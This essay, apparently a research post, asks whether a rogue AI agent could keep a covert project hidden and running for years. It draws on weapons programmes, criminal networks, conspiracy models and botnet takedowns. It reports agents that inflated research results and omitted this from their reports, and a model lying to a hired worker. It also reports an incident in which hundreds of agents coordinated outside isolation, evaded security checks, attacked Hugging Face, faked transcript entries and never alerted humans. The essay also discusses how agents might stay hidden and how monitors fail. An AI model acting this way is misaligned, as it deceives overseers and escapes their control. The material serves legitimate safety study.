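The strongest objection to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book comes from the political scientist Jacques Hymans, in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues. Hymans admires the book but asks how the Soviet biological weapons programme accomplished anything if secrecy and bad management are so damaging. The programme continued in secret after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, and it produced them in very large quantities.

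Her answer is that Soviet scientists inherited a long tradition of research in the relevant fields. Hymans considers this plausible but incomplete, since Iraq also started with a reasonably strong scientific base, which it lost when the regime replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. He suggests that the size and disorder of the Soviet programme, which the book treats as handicaps, may have helped by giving scientists room to work without constant interference from Moscow.

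Hymans also complains that the book never defines success. The South African programme looks like a failure if its aim was a battlefield weapon, but it did provide poisons for assassinations, its main assignment. The Soviet programme had a dangerous accident in 1979, years before it had what the book treats as a finished weapon. A project can therefore do serious harm while falling well short of its goals.

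The objection seems right but incomplete. A secret project can succeed, particularly if it is large or its aims are modest. But secrecy is still likely to make the work slower and more expensive, and a state can absorb the delay and expense much more easily than a small group can. How much secrecy hurts a project seems to depend largely on whether the people who know about it already have, between them, the skills it needs.

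### What changes when the actor is an AI model

A capable model starts with far more written expertise than Aum's dozen leaders had. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous abilities. It treats none of them as High in AI self-improvement. The thresholds differ between categories, so the ratings aren't directly comparable, but they fit a pattern in which a model's knowledge of established fields exceeds its ability to do new research.

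Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier she describes. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of an interview with her, new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create. People have predicted since the 1980s that new technology would make weapons work easy for the untrained, and scepticism like hers has a good record. But her cases all involve people using tools, and some of her reasons for scepticism no longer apply if the AI system does the work itself.

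Teaching a scientist's know-how to someone else takes months, whereas a copy of a model's weights immediately has whatever practical skill the model acquired in training. In principle, an agent could also split a problem among many copies of itself and let them discuss it freely without telling outsiders, much as scientists did at Los Alamos.

Comparing copies of a model to the scientists at Los Alamos is too generous in one respect. The scientists had different training and disagreed with each other, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and have the same gaps, so adding copies doesn't supply a skill the model lacks.

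An agent also has to learn things on the job that its training did not cover. It usually retains what it learns only until the conversation ends, unless it writes notes, which have the same limits as any written instructions. A model's developer can train it further, but that takes more compute and expertise. Still, models are getting better at learning from practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a test in which a model plays the same board game ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models (Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2) are the first to improve substantially over the ten games. However, a board game has fixed rules and a clear result, which makes it much easier to learn from than most practical work.

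### Tests of original research

A long project would probably run into problems that nobody has written up, so its prospects depend on how well agents do original work. Two studies from 2026 tested this directly in AI research.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave agents a problem that human researchers had recently solved in a paper the models had never seen. The agents had to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Each agent got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

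Both models also overstated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working notes showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Aum's lieutenants similarly misled Asahara about their progress. An agent that divided a covert project among its copies would have to check their reports too, and might have only other copies to do it.

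A second part of the study bears even more directly on tacit knowledge. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, and the researchers gave Fable 5 its full text in a separate experiment. None of the three models matched the original result. Fable 5.1 started to build the published method but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. Having the paper was not enough, as it had not been for the laboratories that Collins studied, although the models worked entirely on a computer.

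Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a less structured task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, further money for experiments and full web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

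The ways in which the agents failed would matter a good deal to a project with no human supervisor:

- They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.
- They spent less than half of the budget for running the model and stopped with hours to spare, although their papers did not meet their own standard.
- They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and got many of the same objections that the human experts later raised, but mostly responded by adding caveats.
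- They lost track of explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

The third is perhaps the most telling. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy cuts people off from those who could tell them what is wrong, but these agents had useful criticism available and did not know how to use it.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work and had already answered the question in their own way. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, but a repeat on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

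Companies' own accounts are more favourable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly loose instruction. Kirgis and colleagues note that the system card does not mention this contribution. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents can now complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in one category. Results on ordinary office work are similar. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best models scored 65 per cent on average.

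A person with these results would be a useful assistant but a risky choice to run a project alone for two years. However, the models in the two research studies are several months old, and the abilities being tested keep changing.

Limited compute would also restrict experiments. An agent with two rented chips would need about two months of continuous use to get through 3,000 chip-hours, and it would also need those chips to run itself. A small covert project could therefore make few attempts of the size that Owen and Bye allowed, and both of their agents used up such an attempt and achieved little.

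### Mathematics and cryptography

The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In cryptography, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

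These results show that AI models can have deep knowledge and original ideas, so the difference is more likely to be in how quickly and reliably they find out whether an idea works. They can check a formal proof line by line with a program such as Lean, and test an attack on a cipher by seeing whether it recovers information. In Owen and Bye's training experiments, by contrast, a useless method could look good by luck, and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

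Secrecy gives a human group worse feedback on its work, but an agent can run a proof checker on its own machine without revealing anything to anyone. Covert work in mathematics or software would therefore avoid most of the conflict between secrecy and learning that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, while a project that had to build something physical would face almost all of it.

Cost and access still matter in these fields. The HAWK result took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, enough to rent two H100 chips for roughly a year and a half to two years. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that another of the year's major proofs relied on an Anthropic model that the public cannot use. An escaped agent built on a weaker open-weight model might not be able to do such work.

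### People as hands and as witnesses

A project that involved physical work would need human help, since even robots need people to load and repair them. The agent could pay people, deceive them or find some who sympathised with it. It could also coerce them, as the Zetas cartel did when it kidnapped engineers for its radio network, but that would create witnesses with a strong reason to talk.

An early test showed that an AI can deceive a hired worker, but that doing so is risky. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, with some help from the researchers running the test, had asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Even this brief job made the worker suspicious, and a site like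 TaskRabbit keeps records of the account, messages and payment that an investigator could later use to reconstruct what happened.

The people whose skills a covert project needs most are also the most likely to recognise what it is for. Simple errands are the easiest to hand out without explanation, because a courier doesn't need to know what is in a parcel, but someone who has to find out why a device doesn't work must know what it is supposed to do. Tacit knowledge also passes between people through long contact, which gives the helper many chances to notice something odd about the employer.

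An agent inside an organisation that trusts it would find it easier to get physical work done, because technicians and contractors already do such work for the organisation and few of them would question an instruction that arrived in the usual way. These workers would know less than a hired accomplice, but they would remember the job, and the organisation would have a record of it.

Loyalty does not reliably keep a project secret. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor in Aum's inner circle who took part in the subway attack, confessed to police within two months, and his confession helped them arrest the others. Danzig and colleagues got much of their information from men who had once helped keep the secret. A stranger hired online by an agent would have even less reason to protect it.

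Witnesses are of little use, though, if nobody follows up on what they report. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell when Aum was releasing material from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential area. The police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack, almost two years later.

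## Operational security and how hidden projects are exposed

Investigators usually start with something a hidden project needed, such as a message, a payment or a helper, and trace the rest of the project from there. They seldom start with its goal. A project that does less gives them fewer leads, but it also makes less progress.

### Secrecy against efficiency

Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit studied this conflict in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks* (2007). People who talk often can divide up work and fix problems quickly, but police can intercept what they say, and anyone arrested will know more about the others. Morselli and colleagues argued that how soon a group must act largely determines whether it favours efficiency or security. Drug traffickers have to keep goods and money moving, so they accept frequent contact around a busy core. A terrorist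 cell preparing one attack can wait, so its members need little contact.

The terrorist network in their comparison carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. The network analyst Valdis Krebs had mapped it from news reports. The 19 hijackers were on average more than four steps apart, so a message between two of them would typically have gone through several others. Krebs found that a few meetings cut the distance to under three steps. Even this patient group had to take extra risks to coordinate.

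A rogue agent running a covert project might have as much time as the hijackers had, but it would have to keep dealing with suppliers, as the traffickers did.

*Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) describes how a Montreal network changed under police pressure. For about two years, Canadian police seized its shipments without arresting its members, and recorded their phone calls as they adapted. The network became less centralised, and different people became critical to it. Morselli and Petit suggest that this flexibility, usually considered a strength, may contribute to a worse collapse under intensive surveillance. A likely reason is that each rearrangement requires new contacts while the police are listening. An agent that changed hosts and suppliers after each scare might have the same problem, but only if somebody was already watching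 it.

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) presents a formal economic model of the trade-off between trust and secrecy in criminal groups. Criminals can't take each other to court, but holding damaging information about each other can keep them to their promises, because a member who cheats risks being betrayed. That information also helps the police once they catch someone. In the model, either small cells or a hierarchy can be the best structure, depending partly on whom the authorities choose to pursue.

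### Shapiro's dilemma

Leaders also need to know what their subordinates are doing. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro treats terrorist groups as organisations with ordinary management problems, and asks whether the tools they use to monitor and discipline their members create weaknesses that governments can exploit. A member in the field may waste money or attack targets that the leaders would rather leave alone. To prevent this, leaders have to ask for reports and accounts, which can be used as evidence against the group.

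Some of the evidence is mundane. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, complained to a colleague in Yemen about the purchase of a new fax machine and asked what had happened to the old ones. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled the city in 2001. In 2007 American troops near Sinjar, in Iraq, captured forms on which al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch had recorded details of nearly 700 foreign recruits.

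According to Shapiro, groups keep such records despite the danger because without close supervision they tend to carry out overlapping and self-defeating attacks. The danger is that the capture of a leader often unravels the organisation (summarised in Boing Boing, 2013).

An agent working alone would have no subordinates to mistrust, but it would still rely on written notes, and any copies of itself it used would have to report to one another. A project run by AI might therefore keep more detailed records than one run by humans, and investigators who found those records could read the project's whole history.

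### EncroChat and ANOM

A group that keeps few records can still rely on someone else who keeps them. Two companies that sold encrypted phones, mostly to criminals, show how much a group's secrecy can depend on one supplier.

EncroChat sold encrypted phones to about 60,000 users, who paid around €1,000 for a handset and €1,500 for every six months of service. French police traced its servers to France, and from April 2020 a French and Dutch team collected messages from the users' phones. The company noticed in June and told its customers to throw the phones away, but by then the police had been reading their messages for more than two months. By June 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide from the operation.

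The FBI ran the second company, ANOM. After American authorities shut down another phone company, Phantom Secure, in 2018, a developer building a successor offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI could then get a copy of every message. Criminals recommended the phones to each other, and the number of active users roughly tripled after police disrupted a rival service, Sky ECC, in March 2021. When police revealed the operation that June, they had collected about 27 million messages from some 12,000 devices and arrested more than 800 people.

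Thousands of people who had never met therefore shared a weakness, and being careful in other ways did little to protect them. A rogue agent would also have dependencies, such as a host, and several apparently separate parts of its project might share one.

ANOM's users also kept working for well over a year after they had lost their secrecy. Aum's leaders had mistaken a fraud case for the start of a raid, while ANOM's users believed they were safe when they were being watched. Investigators may therefore still be studying a project that nobody has disturbed. This also makes it harder to estimate how long secrets last, because arrests can come long after discovery.

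### The arithmetic of staying hidden

If a project has the same chance *h* of exposure every month, independently of other months, its chance of remaining hidden after *n* months is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The first two rows of the table use this formula, and the third mixes two kinds of project.

| Monthly chance of exposure | Still hidden after two years | Still hidden after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 30% |
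| 5% | 29% | 5% |
| 1% for half of projects, 9% for the other half | 44% | 28% |

A project would need *h* to be below 0.18 per cent, or about one chance in 570 each month, to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years. Nobody has measured *h* for a covert project run by people or by AI, so these figures are only illustrations.

The average monthly risk in the third row is also 5 per cent, yet more than five times as many projects survive for five years as in the second row. Because the careless projects come to light early, about 88 per cent of those still hidden after two years are careful ones, and the average risk among all those still hidden has fallen to about 2 per cent a month. A police force that catches most projects in their first year could therefore do much worse against the rest.

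Risk also changes within a single project. One month with a 40 per cent chance of exposure reduces a project's chance of staying hidden about as much as a hundred months at 0.5 per cent each. Khan's decision to take Libya's order was probably a risk of this kind. Investigators may also improve, as the Israeli army did at finding tunnels. Logs and payment records can last for years, so an old action may expose a project even if everything since has been done carefully.

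A project's risk of exposure also depends on whether its helpers' risks are independent. If ten helpers each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance per month of giving the project away, its monthly risk is about 4.9 per cent. If their only weakness is a shared phone supplier with a 0.5 per cent monthly chance of failing, the project's monthly risk is also 0.5 per cent. The project will probably stay hidden for much longer, but if the supplier fails, the police will find all ten helpers at once.

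### Grimes's model of conspiracies

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to estimate the risk from real cases in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test whether the huge conspiracies that some people believe in, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. For a group of constant size, his formula is

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

where *L* is the chance of exposure within *t* years, *N* is the number of people who know the secret and *p* is each person's chance of revealing it in a year, by accident or on purpose. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that did come out: the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. On the assumptions kindest to the conspirators, *p* was about four in a million.

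With that value, a moon hoax involving 411,000 people would have had a 95 per cent chance of being exposed in less than four years. To keep the risk of exposure under 5 per cent for five years, a conspiracy could have no more than about 2,500 members.

Critics soon found that, for groups whose members die or leave, the published formula allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. The journal printed a correction. The formula also uses a yearly probability as if it were a rate. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the formula implies that even an infinitely large conspiracy would need three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure.

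The data are also weak. All three secrets had come out, which makes leaks look more likely than they are. But Grimes counted very large numbers of people as insiders, including about 30,000 at the National Security Agency. If most of them knew nothing, each real insider was more likely to talk than he estimated. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

Grimes's main conclusion, that very large conspiracies rarely last, may still be right, but his formula is of little use for small groups that somebody is hunting, because it covers only leaks from inside. It gives ten people keeping a secret for five years a 0.02 per cent chance of exposure, which is far too low for a group like the IRA. It gives a project with no human members no chance of exposure at all, yet such a project came to light within days in July 2026.

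### How the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident came to light

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more persistent research model that it did not intend to release. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, using an internal software service as a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they mainly hoped to learn how the test was scored.

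OpenAI had several earlier chances to understand what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Even after the service failed on 4 July and OpenAI rebuilt it, incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages, which resumed on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

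Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The AI system it uses to sort through security data connected several signals that together suggested an intruder. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, though the company did not know which model the agents used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems prompted a new investigation, which found stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials the next day and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that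 both companies were investigating the same event.

Discovery therefore depended heavily on there being a victim outside OpenAI. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's systems, only OpenAI's own alerts could have exposed them, and the earlier alerts had led to repairs but had not stopped the activity.

cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that concealment was not the main problem. Some agents wrote openly that what they were doing was illegitimate, but it is hard to pick out such passages reliably among millions of runs. The first signs that staff could act on came from data about the company's infrastructure. OpenAI thinks the monitoring of written reasoning that it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be so, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and it leaves open how many false alarms the same monitor would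 raise on an ordinary day.

### What records remained

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. They checked a random sample of messages against the transcripts and concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95 per cent of the agents who wrote relevant messages and a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Crashes and resets had erased some passages, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in hours from its own log of more than 17,000 events.

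The agents had faked entries in about 7 per cent of these transcripts. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely considered human readers. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler fakes, since a good enough one would leave no sign in the transcript.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Most of what is known about the first messages in May and the later activity on OpenAI's systems therefore comes from OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called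 the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US board that investigates plane crashes.

### Why this was not a long covert project

The messaging lasted about ten weeks, from 12 May to 20 July, but no single group of agents kept it up for that long. The main message board in the investigation was active from 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and activity then dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but they do not know what.

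The agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident plans beyond it. OpenAI supplied and paid for the chips, so the agents did not need to find money or a host. They did try to get around automated security checks that blocked their next step, but showed little interest in staying hidden from people. The incident is therefore good evidence that large numbers of agents can work together without permission, but weak evidence about whether they could keep a secret for a year. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, still describes the incident as the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI has identified from its models.

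Work can evidently outlast the agents that began it if their notes survive. In this incident, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to organise hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The notes also allowed investigators to reconstruct the incident.

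### Whether copies make safer conspirators

People betray secret projects for money, out of fear, or to shorten a prison sentence, as ANOM's developer did. A technician for the Zetas became an informant, and a member of Aum's inner circle confessed. The attack is the best available test of whether copies of an AI model are more reliable than people, because about 95 per cent of the agents in it were copies of one model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

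The agents were remarkably loyal. Of the 533 already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused outright. None alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six that considered it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, criminals cooperate partly because they could ruin each other, but these agents cooperated without that threat.

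If 700 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of going to the authorities, the chance that none of them would is less than 0.1 per cent. But copies of a model don't decide independently. Their silence is closer to one decision repeated 700 times, so it would be rash to infer that AI agents in general won't inform on each other. Some of these agents noted that they had no obvious way to report what they saw, and nobody had offered them a reason to. OpenAI had also trained the main model to work with other agents. If a developer instead trained a model to report this kind of behaviour, most of its copies might do so, because they tend to make the same decision.

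The copies also shared their mistakes. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers that the test required, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not running. The agents exposed themselves through the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this false belief. A group of people might have made the same mistake, but 1,200 people with different backgrounds would probably have included somebody who tried submitting an answer to see what happened.

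The agents' habits were just as uniform. They began their messages with the same two letters, a convention one agent started and the rest copied. OpenAI found 1,196 of the transcripts by searching for those letters together with the message board's name. Investigators can seldom find that many human smugglers from the way one of them writes messages.

Copies may have another advantage over human conspirators, because the investigators may rely on a copy of the same model. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it was lying to protect the other copies,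 but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using a different model would reduce this risk, though other models may share some of the same tendencies.

On this evidence, copies of an agent are less likely than people to betray a project, but one discovery is more likely to expose all of them. A discovery would help investigators less if the copies were spread over many hosts. OpenAI could find these agents with one search only because they had all run on its own systems.

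## Maintenance and keeping a hidden system running for years

A hidden project needs maintenance even if nobody is looking for it. Parts wear out, contracts end, and the people who understand the system leave or go to prison. Of the six cases in *Designing Danger*, the Zetas' radio network probably depended most on maintenance, because it was useful only while it kept transmitting.

### The Zetas' radio network

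The Zetas started in the late 1990s as the armed wing of Mexico's Gulf cartel, which recruited many of them from the army's special forces. Street lookouts used the Zetas' radio network to warn of patrols, and commanders used it to direct drug shipments and attacks. Mobile phones were a poor alternative because the authorities could easily tap them and much of the countryside had no coverage. *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* (Halverson, 2016) describes an encrypted network that grew to reach from Texas to Guatemala and lasted from 2006 to 2011.

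Its architect was José Luis Del Toro Estrada, known as Tecnico, who had a small radio shop in McAllen, Texas. According to Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico*, the first antennas went up in the border city of Matamoros around 2004, and the big expansion began around 2006. AP's *Mexico's cartels build own national radio system* (2011) dates the whole network to 2006. By 2008 the system worked in most Mexican states. It had probably cost tens of millions of dollars, which a single large cocaine shipment could have covered.

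The cartel organised upkeep from the start. Del Toro Estrada's plea agreement, as AP reports it, describes a staff of specialists who ran and maintained the system and researched new technology. The cartel boss in each smuggling territory had to buy the local towers and repeaters, which pick up a radio signal and send it on. The Zetas recorded this spending in ledgers. Some towers were hours on foot from the nearest road. Small Wars Journal's *Mexican Cartel Operational Note No. 1* (2011) points out that solar panels reduced battery maintenance, which probably also meant fewer trips that someone might notice.

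Officials disagree about what the Zetas had. Current and former American officials told AP that it was a single network, while a Mexican military official said it was a series of local systems that technical limits kept apart. They may have been describing different years, since Del Toro Estrada's knowledge of the network ended with his arrest in 2008, and the Mexican official was talking about equipment that the army and navy found in 2011. Upkeep also differs, because a single network can send messages around a lost tower but needs somebody who understands the whole of it, while a local system needs only a competent local technician.

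### Three years without its architect

American agents arrested Del Toro Estrada in September 2008, during an operation against the Gulf cartel that led to about 900 arrests. He pleaded guilty, told the US Drug Enforcement Administration about the network and left prison in June 2012. According to Popular Science, his information probably helped the Mexican military, but the large raids came only in 2011, three years after his arrest.

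| Raids in 2011 | Place | What the Mexican forces took |
|---|---|---|
| September | Veracruz | 13 large antennas and seven trailer trucks; 80 arrests, including six police officers |
| November | Torreón, Coahuila | A control centre with equipment worth about $350,000; four arrests |
| December | Coahuila, Nuevo León, San Luis Potosí and Tamaulipas | 167 antennas, 155 repeaters, 166 power supplies, 71 pieces of computer equipment, 1,446 radios and 2,660 phones |

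According to Popular Science, the cartel reinstalled towers and antennas when the troops pulled out. A soldier in the border city of Nuevo Laredo told AP that a new antenna quickly replaced any that the authorities took down. A former Mexican official told VICE's *Radio Silence* that stopping this would have required keeping people in those areas all the time, which he considered impossible. It is less clear whether the large system recovered. An analyst quoted in Small Wars Journal described it in December 2011 as largely disabled, and Halverson's account ends the same year. Individual sites were easy to replace, but linking them across half the country took planning and skill that the Zetas may no longer have had.

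The network ran for six years, but American investigators knew about it by 2009 at the latest. In KCUR's *Mexico Busts Drug Cartels' Private Phone Networks* (2011), Scott Stewart, a former US State Department agent, said that Mexican and American intelligence were certainly monitoring it, and that Mexico must have decided that crippling it was more useful than listening to it. InSight Crime thought that the Zetas had not mastered their equipment and were probably exposed to eavesdropping. The network lasted mainly because the Mexican state did not control the land it stood on.

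### The missing technicians

In June 2009, nine months after Del Toro Estrada's arrest, gunmen kidnapped nine technicians of the phone company Nextel from their hotel in Nuevo Laredo. VICE cites the news site Animal Político's count of 36 communications specialists who disappeared in the region between 2008 and 2012. Popular Science also gives a minimum of 36, including the nine from the hotel. KCUR reported in 2011 that none of the telecommunications cases had involved a ransom demand, which is unusual for kidnappings in Mexico. Wives of several of the missing men believed a cartel was forcing their husbands to work.

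Robert Bunker of the US Army War College told VICE that he doubted this. Captive engineers could turn on the cartel at the first opportunity, for example by sending a distress call over the network they were repairing, and the Zetas could afford to pay for loyal experts. Bunker estimated that training an expert from scratch, including two university degrees, would cost under $250,000. Tristan Reed, an analyst at the intelligence firm Stratfor, thought forced labour was feasible but noted that kidnappers in Mexico targeted every kind of person. The former official told VICE that the cartels used both captives and willing recruits, and that a captive who called for help would be killed.

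The timing, the shared profession and the lack of ransom demands make forced labour the most likely explanation for at least some of the cases, but the evidence is circumstantial. If that explanation is right, replacing one architect created dozens of new reasons to look for the network. The disappearances drew much more attention than a painted antenna on a remote hill. The missing men's families organised, their employers could name their skills, and a Senate commission took up their cases in 2011.

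### Emotet's takedown and return

Criminal software needs the same kind of upkeep, but more often. Emotet, which researchers discovered in 2014, was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Its operators sold access to other criminals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts its size at about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. According to an FBI official, the American investigation began when a small school system in North Carolina called its local FBI office.

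In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took control of the servers behind the Emotet malware and shut the system down from the inside, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Investigators had spent nearly two years mapping it. *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021), from Britain's National Crime Agency, reports that the group behind Emotet moved $10.5 million through one virtual-currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 maintaining its infrastructure in that time. Those payments helped the police, who could link payment and registration details to people who had used Emotet.

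Upkeep also gave the police a way to reach the infected computers, which regularly fetched updates from Emotet's servers. The police gained access to those servers and replaced the malware there with their own file. The infected computers downloaded it at the next scheduled update, and the file cut them off from Emotet's operators. On 25 April the police had the malware uninstall itself everywhere (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021).

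At the time of the Emotet takedown, an FBI expert told reporters to expect attempts to rebuild the botnet, and CyberScoop noted that botnets often survive until their masterminds are arrested. Emotet was back on 14 November 2021, almost ten months after the takedown. The operators of another botnet, TrickBot, helped by installing Emotet on machines they already controlled.

*Emotet Redux* (Black Lotus Labs, Lumen, 2022) measured the botnet's recovery. By early March 2022 the new botnet had included about 130,000 computers in 179 countries, roughly 8 per cent of the earlier total, though counted over less than half the time. The control servers returned at once, but the number of infected computers did not grow much until mid-January. Each control server lasted 29 days on average, compared with 38 in 2019. With an average of 77 in use on any day, the operators would have had to replace two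 or three daily to maintain that number.

Emotet spread mainly through Word documents that contained small programs called macros. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet by default, and this routine change may have done Emotet more lasting damage than the police did. The security company ESET, in *What's up with Emotet?* (2023), describes the operators trying one substitute after another, in shrinking campaigns, before their activity stopped in April 2023.

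### How armed groups adapt under pressure

In *Understanding and Reducing the Ability of Violent Nonstate Actors to Adapt*, Vasseur, Serena and colleagues looked for this kind of recovery in 15 armed and criminal groups, including the Zetas, FARC, the IRA and Hamas. They did the study for RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military. They listed 46 kinds of adaptation, such as forming an alliance, finding a new source of income or adopting a new technology, and counted how many each group made in each period of about five years.

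The average was 5 while a group was emerging, rose to 15 in the next period, and then stayed between 15 and 19. Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgency, averaged 31 per period, and FARC averaged about 9.5. All 15 groups adopted new equipment or technology, and 13 survived the loss of a leader.

Vasseur and colleagues advise governments to act early because they find that most adaptations occur in a group's first five years. Their averages do not fit that finding very well, since groups that lasted for decades kept changing at about the same rate. They also studied only groups that had lasted at least ten years, so the sample leaves out any that failed to adapt and collapsed sooner. And they did not judge whether an adaptation helped, so the Zetas' split from the Gulf cartel counts as a change just as a better radio does.

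Even FARC steadily made nine or ten kinds of change in a typical five-year period, so lasting groups do not seem to find one safe routine and keep to it. Before each change, someone also has to notice that the old way has stopped working.

### What an agent would have to maintain

METR judged that the AI agents of early 2026 could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, and much of robustness is ordinary maintenance.

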